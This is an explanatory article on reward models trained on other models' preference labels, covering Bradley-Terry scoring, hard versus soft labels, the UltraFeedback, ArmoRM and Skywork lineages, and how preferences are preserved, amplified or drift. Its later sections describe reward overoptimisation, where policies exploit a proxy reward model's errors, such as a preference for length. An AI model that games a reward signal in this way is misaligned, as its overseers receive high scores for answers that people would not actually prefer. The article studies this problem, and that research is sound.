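# What happens to encoded values when reward models are trained on other reward models' labels

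## Reward models, preference labels and chains of them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score that should predict how much people would prefer that answer to others. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Developers use the reward model in place of people because people cannot read every answer that training produces.

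Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have an existing model do the comparing. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this standard practice in *RM-Distiller*. The new reward model learns from the existing model's labels and can then label data for a successor. After a few such steps, what people originally expressed may be intact, or some of it may have weakened, become more rigid or changed into something else. It helps to look first at what a reward model learns from people.

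### From comparisons to scores

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed paid labellers Reddit posts, each with two short summaries, and asked which summary was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. Each is a preference label, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt someone preferred. To train a reward model on the labels, the researchers took a language model that could already summarise, added an output layer that produces a single number, and adjusted the network until the preferred summaries tended to get the higher number. The language model that a reward model is built from is called its base model.

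The formula that connects scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Chess ratings use an equivalent one. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training minimises the average, over all the labels, of

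loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is small when the model gave the actual choice a high probability and large when it gave that choice a low one.

When answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a push about 2.7 times as strong. When 100 people judge this pair and 73 choose A, the 73 weak pushes cancel out the 27 strong ones, and the gap stays at 1. A score gap can therefore reflect how divided people were. When everybody chooses A, no opposing pushes limit the gap. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) that a preference probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite difference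 in score.

Only the gap carries information. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, give the example of one prompt whose two answers score 101 and 100 and another whose answers score 1 and 0. The model makes the same prediction for both prompts, and the loser at 100 is in no sense better than the winner at 1. (Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.)

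Preference labels leave out much of what annotators think. An annotator who finds A slightly better and one who finds B appalling produce the same label, and the loss ignores the difference, as Zhou and colleagues note. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) add in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that a comparison doesn't show why the annotator made the choice, or whether it reflected personal taste or a view of the public good.

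### What it means for a reward model to encode values

A trained reward model can rank any set of answers to any prompt, and its rankings over many prompts form a pattern. For example, it may regularly rank cautious answers above blunt ones, or arguments from individual rights above arguments from tradition. A reward model encodes values in the sense that it has learned such a pattern from particular annotators working under particular instructions. Researchers can check this without assuming that the model cares about anything.

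Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on multiple-choice questions about contested topics. Each model scored every answer option. Elle converted the scores for each question into percentages and compared these with the percentages of respondents who had chosen each option. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 against the participants in PRISM, an international dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. The models differed less in which groups they matched best. On questions from US opinion surveys, their rankings of demographic groups by closeness of match had an average correlation of 0.67 between models.

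Whose values a model learns depends on how the labels were collected. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, openly acknowledges this. About 40 contractors supplied the feedback, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor, so the labels don't show where others would have disagreed.

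Preference labels capture only part of what annotators value. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the replies, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Some of those who asked for truthfulness wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. Two such people could pick the same answer for incompatible reasons and give the reward model identical labels. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), modelling preferences at best compresses something with many dimensions into a single number. Reward models also have biases that don't come from the annotators. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models trained on identical preference data still ranked value-laden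 words differently depending on their base model.

The policy is the language model that writes the answers and learns to earn high scores. Its behaviour is a poor guide to the reward model's rankings. In the set-up of Stiennon and colleagues, the policy's reward is the score minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as, so the result also depends on that starting model and the size of the penalty. Reward models with the same rankings can therefore produce different trained policies, contrary to Elle's claim that they would produce the same one. For example, doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but halves the relative weight of the penalty.

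In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained policies on one preference dataset with three different algorithms. The probability of a supportive stance on climate change rose by 0.20, 0.01 and 0.27 respectively. Only the first algorithm uses a separate reward model, so this is evidence about policies, not reward models. But it suggests that anyone tracing values down a chain should look at the reward models' own rankings.

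### Distillation

In distillation, one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean had a large network assign probabilities to all ten digits for each image of a handwritten digit, and trained a small network to match them. The large network made 67 errors on the test images. The small one made 146 after ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once they had corrected how readily it guessed that digit. It had apparently learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to 3 on images of other digits.

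Those probabilities are soft labels, which give each answer in a pair its chance of winning, such as 0.6 and 0.4. A hard label names only the winner. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats a soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability, which can come from several raters' votes or from a model's scores. A Bradley-Terry reward model can supply either kind of label. If it scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, its soft label is 0.73 to 0.27 and its hard label is "A". The hard label discards the probabilities, and this loss matters along a chain of reward models.

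In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used a general-purpose language model to produce soft labels, and they note that training a reward model on AI labels is a form of distillation. A language model in this role is a judge, which evaluates answers in words, verdicts or scores and can replace a teacher reward model. According to Zhou and colleagues, most existing methods use the teacher only for hard labels. Fisch and colleagues use "reward model distillation" differently, to mean training a policy to match a reward model's score differences. In a chain of reward models, the student is another reward model.

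### Three ways to build a chain

Such a chain looks like this:

H → R1 → R2 → R3

H is the set of human labels, and R1 is the reward model that learns from them. R1 labels new pairs of answers that no person has judged, R2 learns from those labels, and R2 labels pairs for R3 in the same way. Each step from one reward model (the teacher) to the next (the student) is a link. At every link the developer chooses which pairs the teacher labels, whether the labels are hard or soft, and which base model the student starts from. Any of these choices can change which answers R3 scores higher, even if H stays the same.

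In a straight chain, people contribute only H. Anything R3 learns from the annotators reaches it through R1's labels and then R2's. Where R1 mispredicts the annotators' preferences, neither R2 nor R3 has human data that could correct the mistake.

A developer can instead add new human labels along the way. The nearest published procedures take all their labels from people. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers compared answers from the best policy so far, and the researchers trained new reward models on these comparisons mixed with the older ones. An earlier reward model could influence a later one only through the answers that people compared. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates this type of loop, replacing the people with a gold reward model, a much larger model whose labels are treated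 as correct. Such experiments show the effects of repeated training when every round has new labels from the people or the gold model, so they are weak evidence about labels that one reward model inherits from another.

A reward model can also learn from its own labels. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024), He, Wang and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model human labels for one sixteenth of a collection of about 700,000 pairs. In each of three rounds, the model labelled the rest, then trained on the human labels and those of its own in which its confidence was at least 80%. The filter is essential because, they argue, a model that trains on all of its own labels should perform exactly as it did before. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) uses a similar method. Xu and colleagues restart the reward model from random weights in each round.

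Both He and colleagues and Xu and colleagues keep the human labels in the training set throughout, so neither trains a model only on its own labels. He and colleagues started two language models from human labels, and the smaller model's own labels never made up more than about 57% of its training data.

### Preservation, amplification and drift

Measuring what a chain has done requires human labels that no model in the chain has trained on. Ideally, these labels come from the same annotators as H and were collected under the same instructions. Lee and colleagues measure agreement as the share of pairs on which the model's pick matches the human's, and the same measure works for R1, R2 and R3.

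Preservation means this agreement stays constant along the chain. With 1,000 test pairs and agreement near 75%, the standard error from sampling is about 1.4 percentage points, so a loss of one point per link would be hard to detect until it had accumulated over several links. Agreement should not be expected to come near 100%, because people disagree too. In the Reddit work of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

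Amplification means that a preference present in H grows stronger. Measuring it requires a named feature, such as length. Suppose the annotators chose the longer answer in 60% of the test pairs where one answer is clearly longer. If the reward models' average probability for the longer answer rises link by link to 83%, the chain has amplified a preference for length. The measurement should average the probabilities rather than count the picks. If length were the only thing that mattered, a model that had learned the 60% perfectly would still score the longer answer higher every time, so a count would show 100%.

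Drift means movement toward a preference absent from H. For example, later models may come to favour one side of a feature that the annotators were indifferent to, or that did not differ within any pair in H. A preference that reverses also counts as drift, but one that only fades toward 50% is better described as loss. Bhatia and colleagues use "value drift" more widely, for any shift in the values a model expresses during training, which would include amplification.

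One chain can do all three on different questions. In this hypothetical example, each figure is how strongly the annotators or the models favour the answer with the feature:

| Feature of the answer | Annotators (H) | R1 | R2 | R3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 70% | 70% | 69% | 70% | Preservation |
| Is longer | 60% | 66% | 74% | 83% | Amplification |
| Opens with a compliment | 50% | 53% | 59% | 67% | Drift |

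Overall agreement with the held-out labels might hardly change while this happens. It depends only on which response wins each pair, and many pairs would keep the same winner by a different margin.

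## Where reward models are trained on other models' labels today

The chain H → R1 → R2 → R3 is simpler than what developers build. They mix labels from people, chatbots and earlier reward models in one training set, and they reuse each other's datasets for years. Several open projects have published enough detail to trace where the labels came from.

### The first AI labels

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) is an early example of a reward model trained on a language model's judgements. Researchers showed a language model two answers to a prompt and a principle from a written list (the "constitution"), then asked which answer fitted the principle better. A reward model, which Anthropic called a preference model, was trained on these choices for harmlessness and on human labels for helpfulness. People influenced the harmlessness labels by writing the principles, but did not compare the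 answers themselves. The process had only one step in which a model learned from another model's labels, and the labeller was a general-purpose language model rather than a reward model.

The type of teacher matters because a dedicated reward model gets its preferences from its base model and a set of labels that its developer can list, while a general judge gets them from all of its training and the criteria in its prompt.

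*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) used GPT-4 as a general judge to build what became one of the most widely reused preference datasets. The researchers collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers had described what each score meant, so their own views of a good answer also entered the labels. The ratings of 255,864 answers yielded 340,025 pairs.

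Turning the ratings into hard labels discards how far apart the scores were. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two answers had equal scores in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs.

Cui and colleagues trained a reward model, UltraRM, on the data. When trained only on GPT-4's ratings, it picked the human-preferred answer in 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four human-labelled test sets. Adding three human-labelled datasets to the training data raised the average to 71.0%. Almost all the gain came on the test sets that matched those three datasets. On the fourth, which neither version had trained on, the scores were 65.1% and 65.2%. UltraRM apparently learned about those particular tasks and annotators from the added human labels, but little about human preferences elsewhere.

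### From GPT-4 to ArmoRM to Skywork-Reward

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) then used UltraFeedback to help train ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They trained it to predict 19 separate ratings, such as honesty and code style, and to weigh them differently for each prompt. The roughly 585,000 rated items included 240,000 from UltraFeedback, rated by GPT-4, and 35,000 from Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, rated by people. They trained the weighting on ten preference datasets, which included 340,000 UltraFeedback pairs and 157,000 pairs from Anthropic's crowdworkers.

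ArmoRM also inherited preferences through its weights. Its builders froze an earlier reward model and trained only new layers on top of it. The earlier model had learned from about 700,000 preference pairs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the annotations for those pairs, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues report in *Skywork-Reward* (2024).

Wang and colleagues suggested that ArmoRM could replace GPT-4 in many annotation jobs at lower cost. One such job was labelling the Magpie datasets. *Magpie* (2024) gives a chat model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model writes a question and then answers it. For the preference version of the data, ArmoRM scored five answers to each question, and the highest and lowest scorers became the chosen and rejected answers without any human comparison.

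Liu and colleagues combined a selection of these pairs with three other datasets to make the Skywork collection, which has 81,973 pairs. ArmoRM had labelled 59,539 of them (73%), people had labelled 13,930 (17%) and GPT-4 had labelled 8,504 (10%). The researchers trained two reward models on the collection, with 8 and 27 billion parameters. In October 2024 the larger one ranked first on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers.

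The researchers also used ArmoRM's scores to choose which Magpie pairs to include in the collection. They ranked pairs by the average score of their two answers, then kept the top 30% in mathematics and coding and the top 10% of everything else. As a result, half of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled are mathematics problems, and fewer than 8% are requests for advice. Skywork-Reward could therefore learn far more from ArmoRM about correctness than about contested values.

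Liu and colleagues noticed that the teacher, ArmoRM, often gave higher scores to answers from a small Llama model than to answers from much larger ones. They corrected for this before selecting pairs by subtracting 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from the scores of one of the larger models. This changed which pairs they selected, but it could not change which answer won within a pair, because both answers came from the same model.

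### Later uses of the same labels

The Skywork pairs are widely used. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench that year shared a base model with Skywork-Reward or had trained on very similar data. Some of these models start from Skywork-Reward's weights. URM, for example, adds new output layers to the 8-billion-parameter version, according to *AdaJudge* (2026). Others reuse the labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes most of its 130,000 training samples from the Skywork and UltraFeedback pairs.

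Large companies use this material too. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model from Alibaba's Qwen group that was trained first on 15 million pairs from public forums and then on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The final training stage of this leading 2025 reward model therefore used GPT-4's ratings from 2023.

Researchers who reuse a dataset can easily lose track of where its labels came from. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained on a sample of 10,000 Skywork pairs and described the existing labels as "high-quality ground-truth preference annotations". ArmoRM had produced roughly 70% of the labels in the version they sampled from. They kept only the pairs on which their own teacher agreed with the existing label, so two models, and no person, had approved most of the labels they trained on.

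Skywork-Reward-V2 started from the same pairs, after people and language models had rechecked them. Liu and colleagues trained a first-stage reward model on the rechecked pairs and up to a million more. They then applied this model to tens of millions of already labeled public pairs. If it gave the existing winner a probability above 50%, the pair kept its label. Otherwise, a group of language models judged the pair. A separate reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, served as a second filter. The final eight models learned from 26 million pairs.

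The first-stage model mostly approved labels that others had written, so it has less influence than a teacher that labels from scratch. Its preferences still affect which labels the students see. In an experimental version, the researchers also reversed the labels of pairs they had discarded, so labels from the filtering models and judges replaced the original ones.

### A lineage that starts with people

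Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes how people can supply all the labels at the start of a chain. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) paid three to five annotators to compare each pair of answers and rate one as anywhere from "slightly better" to "much better" than the other. They kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart or averaged out to no preference.

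Filtering left 7,118 pairs and raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So even here, the reward model was trained mainly on preferences that annotators agreed on. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward on these pairs and used it to train a policy, so this reward model is an R1 with no R2.

Nvidia's human ratings were also used in the other lineage. ArmoRM was trained on the original HelpSteer ratings, and 7,221 of the human-labelled pairs in the Skywork collection come from the successor dataset, HelpSteer2.

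### What teachers pass on besides a verdict

Distillation saves the cost of repeatedly running a large judge, as well as the cost of paying annotators. Instead of running the judge every time a policy needs a score, a developer can use it once to label a dataset, then train a small reward model on those labels. In *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), which concerns videos of robots, the judge takes about 2.8 seconds to score a video, while the reward model distilled from it takes about 0.02 seconds.

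RM-Distiller, the method of Zhou and colleagues, has a general judge supply three things besides the usual hard label:

- **Closely matched pairs.** The teacher rewrites a rejected answer with as few changes as possible. One example asks how to get the last element of a list in Python. The rejected answer recommends `L[0]`, and the rewritten one recommends `L[-1]` in an otherwise identical sentence. The student can't tell them apart by length or style.
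- **The size of the preference.** The teacher scores both answers, and the student learns to reproduce the gap.
- **The teacher's way of writing.** The student also practises predicting the teacher's own answers, which helps it keep the general language ability of its base model.

If r is the student's score and s the teacher's, the loss for the size of the preference is

loss = ((r(A) − r(B)) − (s(A) − s(B)))²

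Suppose the teacher scores two answers 8 and 5. The loss is lowest when the student's scores for them differ by 3, and training narrows any larger gap. A hard label alone doesn't limit the gap.

Zhou and colleagues tested the additions with GPT-4o as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. With hard labels alone, the student scored 70.3% on RewardBench. Score gaps raised this to 72.7%, rewritten pairs to 76.8% and the teacher's text to 79.5%. GPT-4o itself scored 82.4%. A student can therefore learn more from a richer signal. But RewardBench has its own correct answers, so these scores don't measure how closely the student's preferences match the teacher's.

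Other recent methods pass on the teacher's reasoning. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a small judge learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning and verdicts. The original preference label is used only to choose which of the teacher's samples to keep, so whoever made the label can reject a judgement but adds nothing to its content.

In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) use dedicated reward models as the teachers. They train three copies of a base model, one each to judge mathematics, code and safety. These are generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict. A student built from the same base model then writes its own critiques, and the teacher for that subject calculates the probability that it would have written each successive word. Training raises the student's probability for a word if the teacher's is higher, and lowers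 it if the teacher's is lower.

The researchers can also show the teacher written criteria that they withhold from the student. For safety, these cover both helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The student learns the criteria only through the teacher's probabilities, so someone reading the student's training prompts would not find them.

### How long the documented chains are

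The table follows the labels through the main lineages. The last column covers only what the builders reported when they introduced each model.

| Labeller | Type | What it labelled | Model trained on the labels | What that model labelled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General judge | 255,864 answers in UltraFeedback | ArmoRM, with data from other sources | The Magpie pairs |
| ArmoRM | Reward model | 59,539 of the 81,973 Skywork pairs | Skywork-Reward | Nothing for another reward model |
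| First-stage Skywork-Reward-V2 model | Reward model, backed by judges | Public pairs, whose existing labels it approved or passed to judges | The final Skywork-Reward-V2 models | Nothing for another reward model |
| Nvidia's annotators | People | 7,118 pairs | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | A policy's answers |

The longest path runs from GPT-4 to ArmoRM, then to the first-stage Skywork-Reward-V2 model, and then to the final models. A dedicated reward model is the teacher in only the last two of these three links, and its influence is weakened in both, because people and judges rechecked ArmoRM's labels and the first-stage model mainly filtered data. The clearest case of one reward model learning from another's labels is the single link from ArmoRM to Skywork-Reward.

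The public record traces these labels back only as far as GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company can say whose comparisons shaped its ratings. Longer chains may also exist without any public trace, because anyone can download ArmoRM or Skywork-Reward and use it to label private data.

Results from Liu and colleagues (2025) allow a rough comparison of models along the path. They tested many reward models on about 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. ArmoRM picked the human favourite 60.6% of the time, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward 62.1%, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 model of the same size 77.3%. Agreement with people therefore does not have to fall at every link. But each student also learned from other sources, and the last had human checking and millions more pairs.

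The comparison can't show whether the original annotators' values survived, because the Arena voters were not those annotators. The original annotators in this lineage are also hard to identify. They include HelpSteer's raters, Anthropic's crowdworkers and whoever supplied the feedback behind GPT-4. No single set of human labels corresponds to H, so researchers can't hold one out to test the later models against.

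## What one round of relabelling keeps and loses

One round of relabelling, such as the one from ArmoRM to Skywork-Reward, has four steps. The developer chooses pairs of answers, the teacher (R1) scores both answers in each pair, the developer turns the scores into labels, and training fits the student (R2) to those labels. Each step can lose something that the original annotators expressed. If no pair contains both a blunt answer and a cautious one, the labels won't include R1's preference between them, and R2's preference will depend largely on its base model. Turning scores into labels can change even a preference that R1 had learned perfectly.

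### How 60% becomes near-certainty

Suppose that 60% of the annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and that R1 has learned exactly this. Its scores for the two answers differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts back to 60%. R1 then labels 100 new pairs of the same kind. The developer can record its predictions in three ways:

| Type of label | What R2 trains on | Probability for A that gives the lowest loss |
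|---|---|---|
| Hard | A wins all 100 pairs | As close to 100% as training can get |
| Sampled | A wins about 60 pairs, at random | About 60% |
| Soft | Every pair has the label 0.6 to 0.4 | 60% |

With hard labels, no example ever favours B. If R2 gives A a 60% chance, its average loss is 0.51. At 98% the loss is 0.02, and it keeps shrinking beyond that, so the gap between the scores widens until training stops. With soft labels, the loss for each pair is

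loss = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

where p is R2's probability for A. This loss is 0.67 at p = 0.6 and 1.58 at p = 0.98, so training pulls an overconfident student back towards 60%.

Sampled labels also record only a winner, but the developer draws each winner at random with a 60% chance of A, so the labels preserve the 60% in expectation. Among 100 pairs, A will typically win between 55 and 65. Among 10,000, its share will typically fall within half a percentage point of 60%. R2 recovers this proportion only if it treats similar pairs alike. As Fisch and colleagues note, preference datasets often have just one label or a few for each pair, while the models trained on them can have billions of parameters. A student that memorised individual pairs would give A a probability near 100% in some and near zero in others.

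R2's labels cannot undo the sharpening. If R2 gives A a 98% chance, even soft labels for R3 will pass on that 98%.

### What hard labels still show

Real pairs differ in several ways, so hard labels can carry more information than this example suggests. Suppose R1 gives the longer answer 0.41 extra points and also rewards accuracy. R1 will prefer the longer answer unless the shorter one scores more than 0.41 points higher on accuracy. R2 can learn how R1 trades accuracy against length if it trains on many pairs with different accuracy gaps.

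R2 cannot recover the scale of R1's scores from hard labels. Multiplying every score by ten would raise R1's 60% to 98%, but the labels would stay the same because each pair would keep the same winner. Hard labels therefore preserve rankings much better than proportions. A developer who only needs to know which answer R1 ranks higher may lose little, but most of the evidence about how divided people were is lost.

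### Minority views and strength of preference

The views of annotators who regularly disagree with the majority disappear from hard labels. If the same 40% of annotators lose the vote on 100 contested questions, R2 learns the majority's answer to all 100, and nothing in its training data shows that anyone disagreed.

Soft labels preserve the size of the minority but don't show who was in it. A label of 0.6 to 0.4 could come from 60 people who always choose A and 40 who always choose B, or from 100 people who each choose A 60% of the time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. So it gives the same small gap to a pair of answers that people strongly disagree about and to a pair that hardly differ in quality.

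Hard labels also discard the size of R1's score gaps. Training R2 on the gaps, as Zhou and colleagues do with a general judge, would keep them. However, the gaps mostly reflect how many people would choose each answer. The human labels don't record how strongly anyone felt, so R1's labels can't provide that information either.

Some researchers have tried students that can represent disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with a set of reward functions. The share of functions that rank an answer higher is meant to match the share of annotators who prefer it. In the 60/40 case, six functions out of ten would rank A higher. Each function represents a coherent viewpoint, so the set can preserve the connection between a minority's answers to different questions.

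Fang and colleagues instead give every answer an average score r and a spread s:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Here Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine r and s, because doubling every r and s leaves every probability unchanged. The researchers therefore added rough labels, from a Skywork reward model or DeepSeek language models, showing whether each answer clears a low and a high quality threshold. In a chain of reward models, these labels would bring in another model's preferences along with the information about disagreement.

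Soft labels don't always help minorities. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares ways of training hate-speech classifiers. On posts that had divided the annotators, the classifier trained on soft labels did not significantly outperform the one trained on majority votes. Both matched the majority on roughly 70% of these posts. This test may understate what the soft labels preserved, because it counts only the category each classifier chose and ignores the probabilities it assigned.

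### Hard and soft labels in experiments

Fang and colleagues also trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on datasets with several annotations per pair, labelling each pair with either the majority's choice or the share of votes (a soft label). This tests the step from annotators to R1, but later steps involve the same choice between label types. As expected, the models trained on soft labels produced smaller score gaps.

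On a test made of Chatbot Arena votes, a model trained on soft labels from the MultiPref dataset picked the winner 59.3% of the time, compared with 57.1% for its hard-label counterpart. The average squared error of its probabilities was 0.236, compared with 0.295 for the hard-label model. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so overconfidence made the hard-label model's probabilities less accurate than that. On RewardBench the hard-label model did better, scoring 75.9% to the soft-label model's 71.7%. When the training data came from another dataset, HelpSteer3, the soft-label model did better on both tests.

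The difference mattered more when the researchers trained policies. They used UltraRM as the gold reward model, whose scores count as the truth. Both kinds of student did about equally well at choosing the best of several answers, but during reinforcement learning the gold scores of the policy trained against the hard-label model soon fell.

The quality of soft labels depends on the teacher's probabilities. In *RLCD* (2023), a 7-billion-parameter language model labelled pairs, and its labels often showed only weak preferences. The reward model trained on these soft labels also had very weak preferences, so the researchers tried converting the labels to hard ones as well. A 30-billion-parameter labeller gave much more polarised labels. The strength of a student's preferences can therefore depend on the labeller's size, even if the level of disagreement among the people being imitated stays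 the same.

When the teacher is a judge that writes its verdicts, the developer may lose information before making any labels. A judge asked for a score from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each number, but developers usually keep only the most likely one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this practice with averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored answers separately, its most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. On those pairs, the averages identified the better answer 72% of the time. Asking GPT-4o to explain itself before scoring reduced the typical spread of its probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale where the full range of scores is 1, so a written explanation can narrow the range of likely scores much as a hard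 label does.

Accuracy tests can miss these changes. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a paper on rating the severity of cyberbullying, found that two models with equal accuracy on majority labels can differ greatly in how well they match the full range of annotators' ratings.

### Copying a gold reward model

If R2 ranks answers as R1 does, it may still be useful despite its overconfidence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested how well copied rankings hold up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of those pairs to train students with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They call the students proxies because each stands in for the gold model during policy training.

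Gao and colleagues used deterministic labels, which always marked the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They had also tried sampled labels but found the results noisier. Because deterministic labels don't record the gold model's confidence, they later multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant that made its probabilities fit a set of soft labels. This can correct the overall scale of the scores, but not score gaps that are too wide for some kinds of pair and too narrow for others.

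With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, all the proxies improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

The researchers then used the proxies to improve policies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score at first rose with the proxy score, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. This is known as overoptimisation.

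To measure how much optimisation had taken place, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised policy gives the same answers with the same probabilities as the original and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-n sampling,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the gold score R:

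Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The original policy has a gold score of 0. The constant α sets how fast the gold score grows with d, and β sets how much the proxy's errors reduce that growth. The researchers estimated both constants from the results, separately for each method. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000. The second formula probably fails when d is close to zero.

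If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, the gain is gone. Beyond that point, the gold model would score the proxy's choices below random answers from the original policy. In the reinforcement-learning formula, the gold score peaks where log d equals α/β − 1.

Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, the gold score would keep rising, half as fast as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

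But the rise and fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same amount on every answer. It still ranks answers perfectly, so choosing by its scores does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the kinds of answers that optimisation selects.

R2 may therefore agree with R1 on ordinary pairs but still fail on answers selected for their high scores. Such selection can also happen within a chain. In the Magpie data, each chosen answer was the one ArmoRM scored highest out of five. This is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of only 0.8, but it means the reward model's errors can affect both which answers enter its student's training data and which are labelled as preferred.

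### What more machine labels can buy

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no simple formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the largest KL divergence from the original policy that the developer allows. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain. When K is the smaller, more labels bring little benefit unless the policy can also move further. When log M is the smaller, moving further risks overoptimisation.

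The theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as random draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so even perfect use of the labels can only find the best of 2M draws. The expected maximum of N draws grows only roughly as the square root of log N. The limit on divergence has a similar effect, because a policy that must stay close to its starting point can't be very selective. These upper limits apply to any method of learning from the labels.

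Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model from Nvidia and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A language model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy.

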